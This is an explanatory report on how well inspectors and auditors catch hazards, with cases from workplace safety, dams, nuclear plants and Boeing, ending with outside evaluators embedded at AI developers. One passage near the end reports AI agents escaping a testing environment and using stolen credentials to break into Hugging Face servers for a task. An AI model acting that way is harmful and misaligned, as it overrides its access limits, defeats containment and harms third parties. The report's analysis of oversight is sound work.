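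The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA had picked the inspected firms at random, but the economists did not have the list it picked from, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. Those firms may have differed from the inspected ones in ways the data did not show.

The same three economists later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. It covered 13,251 workplaces, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Serious injuries fell by about 4% at the workplaces inspectors visited, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical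 significance. The estimate probably understates the benefit, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces the lottery had not selected.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each federal inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, depending on which estimate is right. Employers also had to pay for any improvements.

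These are good results for a cheap visit, but they come from comparing government inspection with no inspection, so they cannot show whether a private auditor would have done better or worse. They also concern everyday injuries from hazards an inspector can see, such as a saw without a guard, rather than hidden hazards, such as unsound rock under a concrete slab.

### Why extra inspections achieved little in Gujarat

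More inspection does not always help much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, the Indian state where they had also tested private auditors, to double the rate of government inspections at some plants. They assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose the plants. The plants became only slightly more likely to obey the pollution limits.

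Officials were already concentrating inspections on the worst polluters. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen. As the audit experiment had shown, the regulator seldom imposed severe penalties on plants only slightly over the limit, so most of these plants had little to fear from another visit.

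Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions. But American evidence also supports targeting inspections. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they would do the most good.

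This evidence doesn't weaken the case for choosing auditors by lottery, which prevents a plant's owner from picking someone lenient. The problem with choosing plants by lottery is that it sends many inspectors to places that don't need them. A regulator probably still needs some random visits, because officials who choose every site can spare a friend's plant and may be wrong about which plants are dirty. Duflo and colleagues found that even the Gujarat regulator's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

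### Oroville: three sets of inspectors missed the same fault

California's Department of Water Resources owns Oroville Dam, the tallest dam in the United States. The Division of Safety of Dams, which inspects the dam for the state, is part of the same department. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, also inspected the dam. Under FERC's rules, the department hired outside consultants to review it about every five years. The 29 public water agencies that the dam helps to supply had to cover the department's costs, and they pressed the department to keep those costs down.

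On 7 February 2017, water pushed through cracks and joints in the concrete chute of Oroville Dam's main spillway and lifted part of the slab. The fast-flowing water then tore away the weak rock underneath. Managers limited the flow down the damaged chute, partly to protect the power station from flooding. Engineers and geologists advised against this because the lake might rise over the emergency spillway, which had never been used. The lake did rise over it, and the hillside below began to erode rapidly. The dam itself held, but nearly 200,000 people had to evacuate, according to KQED's *Oroville Dam Report Finds Water Officials Overconfident and Complacent* (2018).

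The warning signs at the Oroville Dam spillway were almost 50 years old when it failed. According to the Independent Forensic Team's *Oroville Dam Spillway Incident* (2018), geologists had recorded badly weathered rock, in places tens of feet deep, before construction began. The spillway's main designer, who had reportedly come straight from university and had never designed a spillway, assumed that the rock was mostly good. Soon after construction, the chute cracked along the drains beneath it, and large amounts of water ran out of the drains. In 1969 an observer called the flows "mystifying". Later inspectors came to regard both the cracks and the water as normal.

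Many inspectors looked at the chute only from the gates at the top, where they could not see the steep section. A closer look would have shown them more cracks and flaking concrete, which they already considered harmless. The five-year reviews were more thorough but concentrated on changes since the previous review, and the forensic team found passages that consultants had copied from one report to the next. In 2014 a review group discussed almost the same failure that later happened, but dismissed the danger because it believed that the rock would not erode and that the reservoir would stay in place.

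Several outside groups had questioned that belief in the early to mid-2000s, when FERC was considering a new licence for the dam. They used the original records to argue that the hillside below the emergency spillway might erode. FERC asked the department to investigate. In 2005 the department replied that the spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode", but it attached drilling records that showed deep weathering. As far as the Independent Forensic Team could tell, FERC did not notice the contradiction.

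The state office's position inside the department it regulated is unlikely to be the main reason it missed the fault, because FERC missed the same fault and had no such connection. The investigators thought that the department may have taken the office less seriously than it took FERC, but they found no sign that the office was lenient. It may even have been stricter with the department than with other owners, to avoid any appearance of favouritism. However, the finding that the office was not lenient relied heavily on interviews, in which few regulators would admit to favouring their own department.

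Lack of skill explains more of the inspectors' failure at Oroville. The investigators believed that no true spillway expert had played a significant part in designing, inspecting or repairing the dam's spillways before 2017. Both regulators also had too few staff for their workload, and government employment rules made it hard for them to attract specialists. But sending the same kind of inspector more often would have produced more reports that the cracks were harmless. The dam needed a spillway expert with enough time to compare the cracks, the drain flows and the original geological records.

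### Edenville: a regulator that could not make the owner pay

FERC knew for decades about one of the main weaknesses of Edenville Dam in Michigan. Engineers had recognised by 1978 that the dam's spillways could not handle the most extreme flood that might occur there. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) estimates the cost of a big enough spillway at $5 million to $10 million. The dam's private owner, Boyce Hydro, said it could not afford this, and the two previous owners had also made little progress on the problem.

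Every penalty available to FERC would have left the owner with even less money for the work. In September 2018, FERC revoked the licence to generate power at Edenville. This ended the dam's power revenue, but the dam still held back a large lake above thousands of homes.

Michigan's environment department then became responsible for the dam. The state's spillway standard was only half as strict as FERC's, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. State officials knew very little about the dam and struggled to get information from FERC. They had only recently concluded that the dam met the state standard when it failed on 19 May 2020, 20 months after FERC revoked the licence.

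The flood also destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. More than 10,000 people left their homes (Carmody, 2021, *New report blames "rare, but not unprecedented" cause for Edenville Dam failure*). Nobody died, mainly because a county emergency manager distrusted the reassuring reports from the dam's operator and began the evacuation the night before. Under one reading of the official emergency plan, she should have waited until the dam failed.

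FERC had worried that a flood would flow over the top of the dam, but the water never got that high. Loose, wet sand inside the embankment suddenly lost its strength, much as the tailings had at Brumadinho, and part of the dam collapsed in less than ten seconds. The builders had not compacted the sand in the 1920s as their instructions required. Later drilling repeatedly found loose sand, but until 2005 engineers still believed the builders had compacted it.

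Engineers had calculated the stability of only two cross-sections of the 6,000-foot embankment, and neither was in the part that failed. France and colleagues found that an ordinary calculation would have shown that this part was too steep to be safe. The owner could have afforded to flatten or support the slope, as it or earlier owners had done elsewhere on the dam. FERC had spent years demanding a larger spillway, which was expensive, but missed this cheaper repair, which would probably have prevented the collapse. The larger spillway would almost certainly have prevented it too, by keeping the lake lower, but the weak slope might have given way in a later, larger flood.

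Edenville had a technical problem and a funding problem. The owners' engineers did incomplete stability checks, and FERC did not correct this failing. The argument over the spillway was about who would pay. Local residents enjoyed the lake and the higher property values it brought, and the counties collected more tax, but neither had to help maintain the dam.

FERC could not order the owner to breach the dam (cut it open to drain the lake) except in an emergency. Michigan could, but its officials were still studying the dam and had not yet considered doing so. Residents would probably have fought such an order, but France and colleagues think the threat of one might have persuaded them to buy the dam or share the cost of repairs. A public body representing the counties was already arranging to buy the dam when it failed.

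FERC commissioned the inquiry, which gave it an interest in the outcome, but the investigators still concluded that revoking the licence had not reduced the danger. They also recommended giving dam regulators the power to order a breach, carry it out themselves if the owner refuses, and use public money for the work.

### Davis-Besse: inspectors on site and a delayed shutdown

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a dangerous plant, but it hesitated to do so at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Industry fees largely paid for the resident inspectors there, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had no say in choosing them.

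The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid. At Davis-Besse it leaked through cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel and slowly corroded the steel. In March 2002, after the plant had shut down for refuelling and inspection, FirstEnergy discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick lid. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, held back the water. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

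The corrosion had probably been going on for several years. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that inspectors at the plant knew about acid deposits on the lid and in the air monitors. FirstEnergy showed one inspector the rust and acid on the lid during a refuelling shutdown in 2000.

 

The inspectors did not realise how serious these signs were, so they did not fully report them to NRC colleagues who might have understood. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer in those years, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. It gave a similar reason for cutting inspections in 2026.

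In 2001, after cracked tubes turned up at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even its low estimate exceeded the risk it normally accepted. The NRC did not explain its decision for more than a year.

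The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report did not give a balanced account of its actions. GAO also left out FirstEnergy's conduct, because other investigators were still examining it. The report may therefore blame the regulator too much. But the NRC's own risk estimate is hard to dismiss. Its inspectors lacked the knowledge to recognise the corrosion, and its managers were then reluctant to impose the cost of an early shutdown.

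Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the energy ministry and had limited independence and expertise. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulator and the owner of the Fukushima plant had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off the plant's electricity. The regulator did not make the company fix the problem. Like the Japanese courts, the commission blamed collusion, but it also found that officials knew too little to challenge the company's experts. In 2012, Japan replaced the regulator with a new agency outside the ministry.

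### How many dam inspectors American states have

States regulate more than 71% of the dams in the national inventory, according to Normand's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2023). *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks* gives the latest figures on the states' resources. It comes from ASDSO, the association of state dam safety officials, who would benefit from larger budgets.

| Measure | Figure |
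|---|---|
| Average state dam safety budget, 2023 | $1.57 million |
| Lowest and highest budgets, 2023 | $0 (Alabama) and $24 million (California) |
| Average number of inspectors per state | About 10 |
| Dams per inspector | About 173 |
| High-hazard dams in the country, 2025 | About 16,745 |
| High-hazard dams in poor or unsatisfactory condition, 2025 | 2,522 |

An inspector responsible for 173 dams has little more than one working day a year for each. If states regulate the same share of high-hazard dams as of all dams, about 24 of the 173 are high-hazard. Thoroughly reviewing those 24, at one month per dam, would take two years and leave no time for the rest.

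State dam safety budgets have grown by about 60% in ten years, but some states still cannot force an owner to make repairs. Between January 2010 and April 2020, states reported 270 dam failures and another 581 incidents in which a dam might have failed without intervention.

### What more money would change

Doubling all state dam safety budgets would cost about $79 million a year, less than a tenth of what the NRC planned to collect in fees in 2026. The money could pay for thorough reviews of old designs and records, which France and colleagues recommend for all state-regulated high-hazard dams. FERC has required such reviews of the dams it regulates since April 2022. States could share a few spillway experts, since most could not keep one busy all year.

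Higher budgets would not be enough if employment rules stopped agencies from hiring the experts they need. In 2016, other dam safety professionals rated California's programme the best in the country, yet it still missed the flaw at Oroville. Reviewers also need permission to reject their predecessors' conclusions. An outside specialist chosen by the regulator, with no previous work on the dam, would find that easier than an inspector who had accepted the same cracks for years.

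The Association of State Dam Safety Officials estimates that the most critical repairs to non-federal dams would cost $37.4 billion, more than 470 times what all the states together spend on dam safety in a year. Paying inspectors more would not cover these repairs. When an owner has no money for them, a regulator needs either public funds for repairs or the power to drain the reservoir.

A larger budget would not have made the NRC close Davis-Besse on time. GAO recommended that the agency write specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, and the NRC disagreed. Such guidance could set a maximum risk in advance. Managers could still give in to an owner and let a plant exceed that limit, but the guidance could require the agency to publish its reasons each time.

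## Can an industry's own experts inspect it? Boeing and the nuclear operators

The inspectors at Oroville and Davis-Besse saw warning signs but did not understand them. Engineers who design or run the technology might have understood them, and most of those engineers work for the industry. Two American industries have used such people as inspectors. Aircraft makers' employees approve designs on the government's behalf, and nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Boeing's employees approved an aircraft with a fault that killed 346 people. No American reactor has melted down since the operators began their inspections, though Davis-Besse came close.

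### How Boeing's employees came to act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new aircraft design and then each aircraft built to that design. It has too few engineers to check everything, and manufacturers' engineers often know the product better. So for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the work, as aviation regulators elsewhere do. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). By 2018 four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

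Until the mid-2000s, the FAA appointed the individual engineers who acted for it. Many were on a manufacturer's payroll, but each had a contact at the FAA who supervised the work. In 2005 the FAA adopted a new system, phased in over four years, under which it authorised whole companies instead. An experienced company such as Boeing could then choose and manage the engineers who represented the FAA. The FAA had proposed the change to make delegation more efficient. Its specialists also received fewer queries, because Boeing's managers and advisers now stood between them and those engineers.

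The reform changed who chose and supervised the engineers, but Boeing paid them under both systems. One engineer who had worked under both told The Seattle Times that before the reform, representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. In the incentive model, the FAA's control over appointments had kept L high. After the reform, a representative's career depended mainly on Boeing.

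The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff for about 1,500 representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior.

### What Boeing's representatives knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018, a false reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air jet until the pilots lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines jet in March 2019.

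In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated those as well.

Boeing feared that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2013 it decided to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a representative approved this.

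Other representatives saw signs of danger. In 2016 a test pilot had trouble when MCAS activated repeatedly, and a representative asked how well airline pilots would cope. Boeing found "No real requirement violation" and made only minor adjustments. Another representative asked how a false sensor reading would affect MCAS, but colleagues largely dismissed the concern. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and had found the result "catastrophic".

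None of these warnings reached the FAA, and no rule required the representatives to pass them on. Boeing's people asked questions that an outside inspector might have missed, which partly supports the case for using insiders. But their colleagues could settle those questions inside the company.

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. The survey does not show how many representatives gave in to pressure.

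Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is harsh on Boeing and the FAA. But an international panel of aviation regulators commissioned by the FAA reached similar conclusions. It found that FAA engineers would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable. The experts it interviewed said that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer.

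American aviation's safety record is also evidence against a general ban on delegation. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before the Lion Air crash, while manufacturers did much of the certification work. Delegation may be safe for a familiar part such as a seat or a cargo door, which the FAA can judge against long experience, but MCAS was new and could overpower the pilots.

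Better reporting might not have stopped it, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in ways that helped Boeing, as they did over lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in its aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

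### The 2020 law and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate decisions on new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also assigns FAA advisers to representatives and makes it illegal for managers to interfere with the representatives' work.

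Congress also restored some of the FAA's control over appointments. In 2021 the agency complained that Boeing was choosing people without enough expertise, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says Boeing is appointing people lacking expertise to oversee airplane certification*. Under the new rules, the FAA would interview every candidate and could reject any of them.

Penalties for breaking the rules remained small. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.07 million because representatives in two units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between 2017 and 2019. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was almost $20 billion. As late as October 2024, the FAA did not require Boeing to report complaints of undue pressure in enough detail.

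The FAA also took back the job of certifying finished aircraft, then returned it in stages:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA stops Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | It does the same for the 787, because of production faults |
| January 2024 | After a panel blows out of a MAX in flight, it caps production at 38 a month |
| May 2025 | It renews Boeing's general authority to act for it for three years |
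| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | The FAA allows Boeing to build more MAX jets |
| July 2026 | It lets Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again |

The panel that blew out in January 2024 was a door plug, which fills an unused exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA had been certifying every new MAX itself for four years by then, so an FAA employee rather than a Boeing one had declared this aircraft safe to fly. The cabin wall hid the missing bolts by the final check. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to inspect the repair during the work or notice that Boeing had no record of it.

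Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and over eight months the FAA (2026) found similar production quality whichever of them did so. The result would be more convincing if the FAA had rechecked the same aircraft, or if Boeing had not known its work was being compared. It also applies only to final checks that an aircraft matches its approved design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so such a check could not have caught the fault that brought down the two MAX jets.

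### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that owned American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they still pay for. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) puts its staff at about 300, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team combines permanent INPO staff with engineers from other companies' plants. They watch the operators at work, examine maintenance and question managers. INPO then gives the plant a confidential score, with 1 as the best. Once a year it gathers the chief executives in private and shows them one another's scores. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence mostly to these executives'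 involvement and to its highly critical private reviews.

A poor score can also cost an operator money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage to the plants, while the Price-Anderson scheme covers harm to the public. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company must belong to INPO to buy a policy, and that INPO's inspections affect the premium. When a badly run plant has an accident, the other owners share the loss through the insurer. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a similar arrangement for AI developers.

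When peer pressure fails, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Trout describes how, after the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987, INPO got the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the closure without getting its managers to change, so even INPO's best-known success depended on a regulator that could shut a reactor.

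### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% by the late 2000s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules and expanded its inspections after the same accident, and INPO covered every plant, so there is no comparable group without it. In the 1990s some weak plants closed, and competition in electricity markets gave the others more reason to keep running. Even NEI, the industry's lobby group, divides the credit in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) among the owners, the NRC, INPO and a change in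 how the NRC weighs risks.

Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant with few emergency shutdowns probably has well-maintained equipment, but an owner can keep a reactor running when it should stop for an inspection, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse. INPO's teams visited that plant during the years when acid was eating through the reactor lid, and they did not prevent the damage. Peer reviewers may share the assumptions of the people they review.

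### Who gets to see INPO's findings?

INPO does not publish its scores or reports because, it argues, operators admit mistakes more freely in private. This is plausible, but it means that people living near a plant cannot find out whether other operators consider it badly run. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them to the agency voluntarily.

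The industry also controls INPO. At the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies. They have good reason to expose one careless plant, but less reason to approve a standard that would be expensive for all of them.

Secrecy matters less if a public agency does its own inspections. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, now justifies cutting inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but the NRC usually publishes its findings, so cutting its inspections will leave the public knowing less about the plants even if INPO's work is excellent.

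The cuts could also weaken INPO. Trout cites research arguing that the industry's self-regulation survives because its members fear stricter government rules. New companies have been slow to join. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join as a full member in July, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

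### Why the two arrangements worked differently

An accident at one reactor hurts every reactor owner. After Three Mile Island, public opposition and new rules raised costs across the industry, and after Fukushima, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. When Boeing's MAX was grounded, airlines could buy from Airbus. Boeing had much to lose from a crash, but no other manufacturer had as strong a reason to check Boeing's work as reactor owners have to check each other's.

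The reviewers were also in different positions. Engineers on an INPO team can criticise a plant without criticising the managers who decide their next promotion, whereas a Boeing representative who challenged MCAS was challenging colleagues who were under time pressure.

Each industry had a regulator that could ground the aircraft or close the plant, but this power is useful only if the regulator knows about the danger. The NRC could see INPO's evaluations and had its own inspectors at every plant. The FAA relied on Boeing's representatives to tell it what mattered, and they failed to do so for MCAS.

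INPO also had an easier job than Boeing's representatives, who had to judge something new. INPO's members mostly run plants to designs that the NRC has already approved, and it can compare dozens of similar reactors. AI developers change their models constantly, so inspecting them is more like the job Boeing's representatives had.

### Could AI companies set up something similar?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar body in July 2026. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work needs highly paid experts and a lot of computing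 power (CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*).

AI companies meet INPO's conditions only in part:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Yes | Probably, but rivals might also gain its customers |
| Reviewers do not work for the reviewed firm | Yes | Only if it uses outside auditors, whom it usually chooses |
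| Every firm takes part | Every company with an operating plant | No |
| A regulator can act on bad findings | Yes | No American agency has clear legal power to block a release |

Trout argues that AI developers share a reputation, because a disaster at one could turn the public against them all. Reactor owners had the same shared interest but did not act on it until after Three Mile Island, even though the Price-Anderson scheme had made them share the cost of one another's worst accidents since 1975. Trout therefore warns that making AI companies share the cost of a catastrophe may not be enough to make them police one another.

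AI developers also compete much more directly than nuclear operators did. In 1979 most electricity companies served separate areas, so a visiting engineer was not helping a rival take customers. A Google engineer inside Anthropic could learn how to train a better model. Reviewers could avoid looking at training methods, but some dangers come from those methods. With so few companies, each would know that the firm it criticised this year might review it next year. An AI version of INPO would therefore need mostly permanent staff, with engineers on loan only for specific questions.

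Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some smaller developers distrust the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Giving smaller companies and the public seats on the board would partly answer this objection. Insurance could bring in reluctant companies, as it does for INPO. Trout proposes a law that would require developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage them to set up a mutual insurer, which could inspect them all.

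The planned authority's biggest weakness is that no regulator would back it. Its founders modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. But the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan reports that the new body's enforcement powers remain undecided.

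Congress could fill this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That regulator could borrow experts from the industry, as INPO does. Boeing's history suggests that those experts should report directly to the regulator and be required to pass on serious concerns, even when no rule has been broken.

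## Does an unpaid evaluator still depend on the developer?

Boeing employed the engineers who approved its aircraft for the government. METR takes no fees from the AI developers it examines and is funded by donations, but this doesn't leave it free to report whatever it finds. It can study only what a developer lets it see, and its agreements with developers limit what it may publish.

### How evaluators got inside the companies

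In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

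OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that their three researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down and promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do so too and would give evaluators "employee-like access".

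On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should control its models' dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work, and give the results to a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

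Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies later agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But they have no deadline for finishing an audit, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The words "or evaluator" also matter, because an evaluation need not end in a pass or a fail.

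### What each evaluator may see and publish

On 15 October, Anthropic set out its terms for METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

The terms below come from CNA, The Straits Times, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones and the newsletter thezvi, which quotes long passages from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. A dash means that these sources don't give the term.

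| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chose | Access | Staff interviews | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Yes, with no veto | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public |
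| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | Anthropic | Narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | – | Only with approval | – |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR's | – | Less than METR's | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | – | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | Pre-approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential material, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |
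| METR at OpenAI | METR | OpenAI | Records and saved models from one large training run | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Pre-approved researchers | Yes, except results on internal-only models | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | – | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | – |

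The developer chose the evaluator in every case. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluator's team, Mother Jones reports.

Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR uses its own money. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators under Anthropic's plan should own no shares in the developer and take no funding from it. Accenture does not meet the second condition. It is big enough to survive losing the contract, but the loss would do much more harm to Faculty, the Accenture business that does the work, just as losing Vale as a client would have hurt TÜV SÜD's Brazilian office.

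OpenAI gives its four evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said staff are useful because "they tell you what you're missing."

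Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule could keep rumours and misunderstandings out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to reveal what its documents leave out. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers may learn only that something is missing.

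OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The company has also given outsiders access to source code, training data and unreleased models, which few had seen before.

OpenAI says these assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo's is the closest to an audit, because it will judge four stated claims, including one about whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. But thezvi notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A company could therefore meet the accord's deadline for an external evaluator without having that checked.

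### One unpaid evaluator on different terms

METR covered its own costs at both companies in 2026, so comparing its agreements with them shows how much the terms matter when the funding is the same.

Six METR employees at Anthropic have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. At OpenAI, METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second, wider assessment depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope.

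METR could say even less about an earlier pilot at OpenAI, which it and Redwood carried out between 21 July and 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so. Under such a rule, readers cannot tell whether the most worrying finding has been removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

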